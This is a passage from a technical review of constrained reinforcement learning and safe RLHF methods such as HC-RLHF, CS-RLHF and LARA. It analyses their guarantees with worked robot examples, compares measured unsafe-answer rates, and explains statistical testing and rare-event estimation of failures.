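If each harmful response had a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0, like the cost used earlier for failures, harmless responses could not cancel out harmful ones. The average cost would then equal the share of responses that are harmful, apart from the cost model's errors.

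### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF does not check whether the finished model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. On the rest, it trains the language model against a stricter limit,

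mean cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ.

It then runs the trained model on the m prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence bound,

mean cost + t × standard deviation/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", much like the "unresolved" result in Lu and Yi's method.

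The test removes most of the uncertainty about the average, but a model with an acceptable average can still give many harmful answers. The model in the first row of the table gives 10% harmful answers and has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on its mean is about −0.73, so it passes at τ = 0. It would probably fail the training limit. With a batch of 64 answers and the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, K is about 0.69, so the mean would have to be below about −2.5. Because K multiplies the standard deviation, a few extremely harmful answers make the training limit harder to meet.

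According to Theorem 4.2, the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The printed algorithm compares the cost with 0 instead of τ, so for a negative τ the proof works only after subtracting τ from each score.

A more serious problem is that Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone. Their loss depends only on differences between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. Unlike Dai and colleagues' safety labels, this loss does not tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The theorem therefore guarantees that the average cost is below a threshold that may not separate harmless answers from harmful ones.

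In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, no returned model exceeded the limit. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. However, every trained model passed the test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects models that exceed the limit. In a separate comparison with one trial per limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

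### A multiplier without a reward or cost model

Safe RLHF requires three trained models: a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) requires only two. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that, if π is the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀, the reward of an answer y to a prompt x is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), up to a constant for each prompt.

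With a multiplier λ, the policy should maximise R − λC, but no one has collected human comparisons of answers on that mixture. Du and colleagues first train one model on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO and use its log-ratio g₁(y) as the reward R. The final model's log-ratio g(y) should equal R − λC, so the implied cost is (g₁ − g)/λ. They fit this cost to the harmlessness comparisons.

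For example, suppose λ is 2 and answer y is more helpful than y′ by 1, but people judge y more harmful 73% of the time, which corresponds to a cost difference of 1. The final model's log-ratio for y should then be 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 relative to y′, so training shifts the model towards y′.

The method repeats this step while adjusting λ. Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the constraint violation, and these bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes this dependence. The constraint is still on the expected cost. Comparisons alone do not determine whether that cost is above or below zero, so updating λ requires other information about the cost's level.

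On two public datasets, the method outperformed SACPO, an earlier DPO-based method by Wachi and colleagues, and did about as well as the SACPO variant P-SACPO. Du and colleagues point out that both earlier methods require the optimal multiplier in advance.

### Is a fixed penalty enough?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, want to get rid of the adjustable multiplier. They argue that it makes training unstable and that primal-dual methods meet the limit only on average over training. A mixture of policies doesn't help, since nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large language model. Their method, CS-RLHF, instead maximises

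E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

with a fixed λ. This is a rectified penalty, which applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit.

It avoids a weakness of the ordinary penalty in the delivery-robot example. Let the robot take route A with probability p and route B otherwise, so that it earns 6 + 4p and fails with probability 0.01 + 0.07p. Up to p = 2/7, the failure probability is within 3% and there is no penalty. Beyond that, raising p adds reward at a rate of 4 and penalty at a rate of 0.07λ. The result depends on λ:

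- With λ = 100, the penalty grows faster than the reward, so the robot stops at 2/7, the best mixture, instead of always taking B as it did under an ordinary penalty of 100.
- With λ = 50, the reward grows faster, so the robot always takes A and fails 8% of the time.

The two rates are equal at the optimal Lagrange multiplier found earlier, about 57.1. A fixed penalty is therefore enough only if it is larger than this multiplier, which is the value a primal-dual method searches for.

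*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leads to nearly the same condition. It shows that, under Slater's condition, a constrained problem is equivalent to optimising against the worst multiplier in a set, provided the set contains an optimal one. If the set runs from 0 to Λ, the worst multiplier is 0 when the policy's cost is below the limit and Λ when it is above, which gives the rectified penalty with weight Λ. To rule out violations, Λ must be strictly larger than the optimal multiplier. When Λ is exactly 57.1, always taking A ties with the best mixture.

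In Theorem 4.1, which does not involve this multiplier, Pandit and colleagues claim that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best feasible policy. But the proof treats zero as the lowest possible reward, when the lowest is −R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε. Suppose a safe answer has reward −10 and cost 0, an unsafe one has reward 10 and cost 1, and the limit is 0. For ε = 0.6, the theorem as stated allows λ = 16.7. The unsafe answer then scores −6.7 and beats the safe one, although it exceeds the limit by 1, which is more than the 0.6 allowed.

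Even the corrected condition describes the exact solution of the penalised problem, not the model that training produces. The gradient includes the cost at full weight when the measured average cost is above the limit and omits it otherwise, so training can move back and forth across the limit and stop above it. Pandit and colleagues compare this exact solution with the average result of primal-dual algorithms over training, which makes the multiplier look worse than it is.

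In practice, the multiplier λ is chosen by trial. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, all plotted answers scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. In theory, once λ exceeds the optimal multiplier, raising it further does not change the best policy, so the loss of helpfulness presumably comes from large steps and noisy estimates in training.

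CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, a classifier with scores from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that in Dai and colleagues' cost model, comparisons outnumber labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. In their example with about five answers, a safe one scores +0.1. But Dai and colleagues' loss includes both answers' labels with every comparison, so the number of labels grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With that weighting, the same answer would score −0.45, correctly marking it safe.

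Their practical complaint has better support. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF as safe. The new cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe.

Scores between 0 and 1 also make a limit on the average score easier to interpret, but only if the limit is low. With a limit of 0.03, no more than 6% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. If the limit were 0.5, the classifier's cutoff, half the answers could score 1.

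### Weighting answers at inference time

The multiplier can also be useful without any further training of the language model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model unchanged and use λ to choose among its answers. Their method, LARA, starts from the same penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. For each λ, the best policy is then

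π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) exp((R − λC)/β).

The expected cost of this policy never increases as λ rises. LARA therefore samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, reweights them by this formula, and searches for the λ at which the average cost equals the limit. The search is quick because λ is the only unknown.

The formula also shows that, with this penalty, each λ has exactly one best policy. A fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would therefore solve the constrained problem, unlike in the robot example, where A, B and every mixture tied. Dai and colleagues' seven fixed weights may have failed because none was close enough to that multiplier, or because of how training went.

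Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating λ from a limited sample. They state that the expected-cost interpretation applies directly to Best-of-N, which draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest R − λC. They describe λ as a heuristic for methods that steer each token.

The claim about Best-of-N does not hold in general. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often. A has reward 2.85 and cost 1, B has reward 1 and cost −1, β is 1 and the limit is 0.4. The λ that meets the limit is about 0.5, and the formula then gives A 70% of the time, for an average cost of 0.4. Best-of-10 instead returns the candidate with the highest R − λC, which is 2.35 for A and 1.5 for B, so it returns A unless all ten draws are B. It therefore returns A about 99.9% of the time, at an average cost of almost 1. Choosing among the candidates with probability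 proportional to exp((R − λC)/β) would bring the average cost close to 0.4 for large N.

In the paper's experiments, Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods and came close to methods that retrain the model. λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

Pandit and colleagues also use Best-of-N, but they apply the rectified penalty to each answer separately, so a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This is close to what Dai and colleagues originally wanted, although it still relies on the cost model's score. With ten candidates, over 90% of answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

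### How many answers were unsafe

None of the training limits above applies directly to the share of unsafe answers, but several of the experiments measured it.

| Method | Prompts | Judge | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, third round | Dai and colleagues' evaluation set | Crowdworkers | 2.45% |
| HC-RLHF | Test prompts | Its own cost model | 1–3% |
| CS-RLHF | 1,000 random test prompts | Cost model and human experts | 5.6–15.8% |
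| Safe RLHF | The same 1,000 | Cost model and human experts | 7.2–28.6% |
| CS-RLHF | 120 jailbreak prompts | Its own cost model | 12% |
| Safe RLHF | The same 120 | CS-RLHF's cost model | 82% |

The figures for the 1,000 prompts are ranges because the results give human verdicts only for answers that the CS-RLHF cost model accepted. The cost model accepted 898 of the 1,000 answers from CS-RLHF, and the experts found 56 of those unsafe. Any number of the other 102, from none to all, could be unsafe.

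The figures for Safe RLHF range from 2.45% to 82%, depending on the prompts and the judge. The 82% figure, compared with 12% for CS-RLHF, comes from the cost model that CS-RLHF was optimised against, which favours CS-RLHF. The gap was much smaller when human judges compared the two methods' answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. They found CS-RLHF less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF less harmful in 455.

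## What the guarantees cover and why bounds are still exceeded

None of the limits in language-model training applied to the share of unsafe answers, the figure most users would ask about. The other seven cases have similar gaps. A theorem may limit an average when the user cares about single runs, or describe a policy that training reaches only after infinitely many steps. The table shows what the main guarantee covers in each case.

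| Case and method | Quantity bounded | Where the bound holds | Training or final policy | Kind of result | Strongest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning | Expected total of each ranked objective | Each state separately | Final policy | No proof for the thresholded order | Clipping never changes how plans rank |
| Lexicographic learning with a tolerance | Loss relative to the best attainable value | Average over start states | Final policy | Asymptotic | The tolerance is smaller than every gap between action values |
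| Gradient projection: LPA | Expected total of each satisfied objective | Start state | Each update after the threshold is met | One-step, with exact gradients | Concave, smooth objectives |
| Constrained MDPs: primal-dual methods | Expected total cost | Average over start states | Final policy or mixture | Finite number of updates, up to an error ε | Accurate Q-values in every state |
| Constrained deep learning: CPO | Expected discounted cost | Average over start states | Each update, with a large permitted excess | One-step, with exact values | An exact solution at each update |
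| Chance-constrained planning | Probability of any failure in a run | Start state or starting belief | Finished plan | Calculated from the model | The model is correct |
| Chance-constrained learning: the Bellman certificate | Probability that discounted cost exceeds a budget | Average over start states | Returned policy | Finite-sample | A simulator that can start anywhere, and few possible next states |
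| Language models: HC-RLHF | Average score from a cost model | Average over prompts | Returned model | Finite-sample, with a normal approximation | The score measures harm |

Only LPA and CPO have guarantees about individual updates, and both need exact quantities that a learning agent has to estimate. Unlike most methods for constrained MDPs, DOPE has a guarantee that also covers training. The two finite-sample results in the table cover only the policy about to be released, so if the agent trains in the real world, they hold no matter how many accidents it has before release.

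An average over start states can hide a dangerous one. Thresholded Q-learning avoids this by applying its limit in every state, but the total over a run can still exceed the limit.

### When no policy meets the bound

Suppose a cold spell makes every option in the delivery-robot example riskier. Route A earns 10 and fails 8% of the time, Route B earns 6 and fails 6%, and staying at the depot earns nothing and fails 5% because the battery may freeze. The owner's limit is still 3%.

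The safety values are 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, all below the threshold of 0.97, so clipping changes none of them. The thresholded order therefore keeps the robot at the depot, as a strict order would. Reward would matter only if two options tied on safety. LPA would also optimize for the safest option, and it would never start optimizing reward, because it does so only after safety reaches its threshold.

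The constrained MDP has no solution, since no mixture of the three options fails less than 5% of the time. A linear-programming solver would report this, but a basic primal-dual algorithm does not check for it. With the earlier step size of 100 and the best option at each price, training goes as follows:

| Price per failure | Robot's choice | Excess over the limit | Price rise per round | Rounds |
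|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | Route A | 5 points | 5 | 40 |
| 200 to 600 | Route B | 3 points | 3 | About 133 |
| Above 600 | Depot | 2 points | 2 | No end |

The price never settles because the function it is meant to minimise,

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.05λ, 6 − 0.03λ, −0.02λ),

falls without limit as λ grows. The policy does settle, on the same option that the thresholded order picks. That depends on letting the price grow, however, and some algorithms confine it to a fixed set, as Lu and colleagues do after every update. With a cap of 500, the robot would keep taking route B and failing 6% of the time, and the only warning would be a multiplier stuck at its cap.

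Many theorems about multipliers exclude this situation by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet every limit with room to spare. For example, *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes it for language models. A designer who picks a limit without knowing what is attainable cannot be sure the condition holds.

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) use the divergence in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm requires known transition probabilities and alternates between visit frequencies that the MDP allows and ones that the constraints allow. If no frequencies satisfy both, one of its variables grows without bound, but the policy approaches the one closest to meeting the constraints. The variable's growth per step converges to the smallest shift in the constraints that would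 make the problem feasible. For the robot, this shift would raise the limit from 3% to 5%. The algorithm declares a problem infeasible once the visit frequencies have almost stopped changing and still violate a constraint.

Grontas and colleagues tested this on a grid of 625 squares with 45 obstacles, where 5% of moves went astray. The agent had to reach a destination while limiting the discounted share of time it spent on obstacles. Limits of 0.001 and 0.0002 were attainable, but 0.00002 was not. At that limit, the agent mainly avoided obstacles and headed for the destination only if it ended up nearby. When they also required a shorter path, the agent seemed to choose at random between a route to the destination that was not safe enough and wandering in a safe part of the grid.

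This compromise comes from measuring distance to all the constraints together. An owner who cares more about avoiding collisions than about arriving would not want it. With a thresholded order that put collisions first, the agent would reach the destination only as often as the collision limit allowed.

Certified methods return no policy when they cannot certify one. Lu and Yi's algorithm should return "unresolved" for the frozen robot, however many samples it draws, unless its confidence bounds fail. HC-RLHF can return "No Solution Found". This prevents the release of a policy that only looks safe, but the robot still has to do something, and here even standing still fails 5% of the time. The owner therefore needs a fallback from outside the algorithm.

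The owner also cannot learn from the answer that 3% is out of reach. With only three options, the owner could find out by testing each one. After 1,000 trials of an option that fails 5% of the time, the standard error of the measured failure rate is about 0.7 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish it from an option that fails 3% of the time. But nobody can test every policy when there are millions of them.

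### From one ranked problem to several constrained ones

Tercan and Prabhu point out that a constrained solver can handle a thresholded ranking by solving a series of problems. If some policy meets all the thresholds, their order doesn't affect the best policy, and a single constrained MDP is enough. Otherwise, the solver must find the largest k for which some policy meets the k most important thresholds together. One way is to start with the most important threshold and add the others one at a time, in order of importance, until the problem becomes infeasible.

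Suppose the weather is normal again, so the failure rates are 8%, 1% and 0%. The owner wants, in order of importance, a failure rate of at most 3%, punctual deliveries on at least 80% of days, and profit. Route A is punctual 95% of the time, route B 60% and the depot never. The procedure has three steps:

1. Check the failure limit alone. Route B meets it.
2. Add the punctuality threshold. The most punctual mixture within the failure limit takes route A on two days in seven and is punctual on 70% of days, so the two thresholds are incompatible.
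3. Keep the failure limit and maximise punctuality. The robot uses that mixture, and profit plays no part because no other policy ties with it.

If punctuality ranked first, the robot would take route A on four days in seven to reach 80%, and would fail 5% of the time. With a punctuality threshold of 65%, the robot could meet both thresholds, and the two rankings would give the same policy.

With K objectives, this requires solving a number of constrained problems proportional to K. Tercan and Prabhu note that a binary search is also possible. It works because an infeasible set of thresholds stays infeasible when another is added, and it would need only four checks for 15 thresholds.

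Every check requires reliably determining whether the constraints can be satisfied. This can be quick when the transition probabilities are known. On random problems with 5,000 states, ten constraints and many possible transitions, the method by Grontas and colleagues took about 11 seconds, compared with 757 for the commercial solver Gurobi, though the method's objective value was about 3% worse. A learning agent has much less information. A rising multiplier may mean that the limit is unattainable or only that the multiplier is still too low, as it was for the first 12 rounds of the original robot example.

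The different formulations select the same policies under these conditions:

- **Thresholded order and constrained MDP:** some policy meets every threshold, and both formulations allow random choices and use the same start states.
- **Thresholded order and strict order:** no policy exceeds any threshold, so clipping changes nothing.
- **Threshold and slack:** the slack equals the best attainable value minus the threshold.
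- **Chance constraint and expected-cost limit:** a failure costs 1, happens at most once per run and is not discounted.

### Causes of the observed violations

Some violations occur because the algorithm has not solved the problem the designer wrote down. One cause is sampling error. Particle Control planned with 100 sampled disturbances and a failure limit of 1%, and its plans failed 12.4% of the time.

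Function approximation is another reason bounds are exceeded. Cordiano and colleagues' neural controller had a 10% limit on collisions, but from its worst starting point it hit the obstacle in about 71% of runs. Too little training data may also have contributed.

Oscillation can spoil even a small problem with exact values, as in the two-action test by Lu and colleagues.

More samples reduce sampling error, better networks reduce approximation error, and regularisation damps oscillation. Tightening the limit can compensate for some of the remaining error.

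Other violations would persist even with a perfect solver because the stated problem allows them, most often by bounding only an average. When Wagner and colleagues gave CPO an average cost limit of 15 on a swimming robot, only 0.1% of episodes were free of violations, even though the average cost was within the limit.

Local thresholds cause a different mismatch. In Tercan and Prabhu's maze, this mismatch makes the agent cross the penalty tile even when the agent's values are correct.

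Finally, the cost signal may miss the harm. In CS-RLHF, human experts judged that about 6% of the answers accepted by the cost model were unsafe. The cost limit did not penalize those answers, and a stricter limit on the same score might not remove them.

A designer can address a misleading mean with a chance constraint, and local thresholds by tracking the remaining budget or risk allowance. If the cost signal omits a harm, correcting the signal requires new information about what counts as harm. Tests of the finished policy can reveal the first five kinds of violation, but they miss this sixth kind if they count failures with the same cost signal.

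### Testing a small bound

Suppose the owner tests a finished policy on n independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes as very accurate for large n. The table shows the number of runs required and the time one robot would need if each run took ten minutes.

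| Failure limit | Runs with no failure | Runs if the test allows one failure | Time for the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | About 160 | 17 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 470 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 | 21 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,000 | 208 days |

A policy must be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails at half the permitted rate passes the clean test only about 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the rate passes about 74% of the time. The owner also has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If someone retrains the robot after each failed test and every new policy fails exactly 1% of the time, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is above half.

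O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule needs independent runs with a constant probability of failure. Real tests can easily break both conditions. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day for 30 days, and each day's weather decides whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 300 runs then give only 30 independent observations, and if none fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 10% instead of 1%.

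The probability of failure also has to be the same in the test and in use. Suppose the robot fails on 10% of snowy days and never otherwise, and 1% of the test days are snowy. Its failure rate in the test is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of completing 300 clean runs. In a winter with snow on 20% of days, it will fail on 2% of days, twice the limit that the test appeared to confirm.

A test result also applies only to the policy tested, not to the algorithm that produced it. In Tercan and Prabhu's mazes, the same algorithm succeeded in some training runs and failed in others. An owner who retrains the robot needs to test it again, even if only the random seed changed.

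### What rare-event estimation can add

Ordinary testing wastes most of its runs on situations where nothing goes wrong. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 0.036% of runs, so ordinary testing needs about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. At that rate, 50 trials on a real robot would have less than a 2% chance of producing any failure.

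Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in reality, then corrects for the difference. If a situation occurs with probability p in reality and q in the test, each failure in it counts as p/q failures. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose the delivery robot fails only on dark, icy days, which make up one day in 1,000, and then fails 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%. The owner simulates 1,000 days, of which 500 are dark and icy and 500 are ordinary. About 50 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

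50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

This is the correct rate, and the standard error is about 14% of it. Ordinary sampling would need over 500,000 runs to be as precise.

The method depends on the owner knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the robot also fails on half of all very hot days, which are just as rare, so the true failure rate is 0.06%. The 500 ordinary runs would include a hot day only about 39% of the time. In about 78% of tests, the owner would see no heat failure and would estimate a rate near 0.01%, a sixth of the true rate. A single heat failure would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 0.21%.

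Keeping some ordinary runs in the mixture at least makes every kind of failure possible in the test. The Go2 evaluation includes a similar safeguard. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with finite-sample guarantees. An owner who needs an upper limit could use it instead of an estimate without guarantees.

Language models are a harder case because a rare failure can take a huge number of forms. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) fix a prompt and train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. To estimate how often the original produces the event, they sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. The training objective has one term that rewards progress towards the event and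 another that keeps the copy close to the original. If a few samples start to dominate the weights, the algorithm strengthens the second term.

Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. They report that an earlier method by Angell and colleagues improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities near one in 10,000.

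The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true probability could therefore easily be anywhere between about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. To support a limit of 10⁻⁷, a designer would want an estimate well below 10⁻⁸, and even that margin would be based on typical errors rather than a guarantee.

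If the copy rarely produces a form of the event that is common in the original, the estimate can be far too low, for the same reason that the robot's owner missed the heat failures. The models were also small, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling. Each estimate applies to one fixed prompt, so a limit across all users would also require averaging over their prompts.

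Rare-event methods therefore work best alongside ordinary tests. In the robot example, the 1,000 simulated days give a precise estimate of the known danger from ice. But even if the 500 ordinary days pass without a failure, the risk from unsuspected causes could still be as high as about 0.6%, which is 60 times a limit of one in 10,000.
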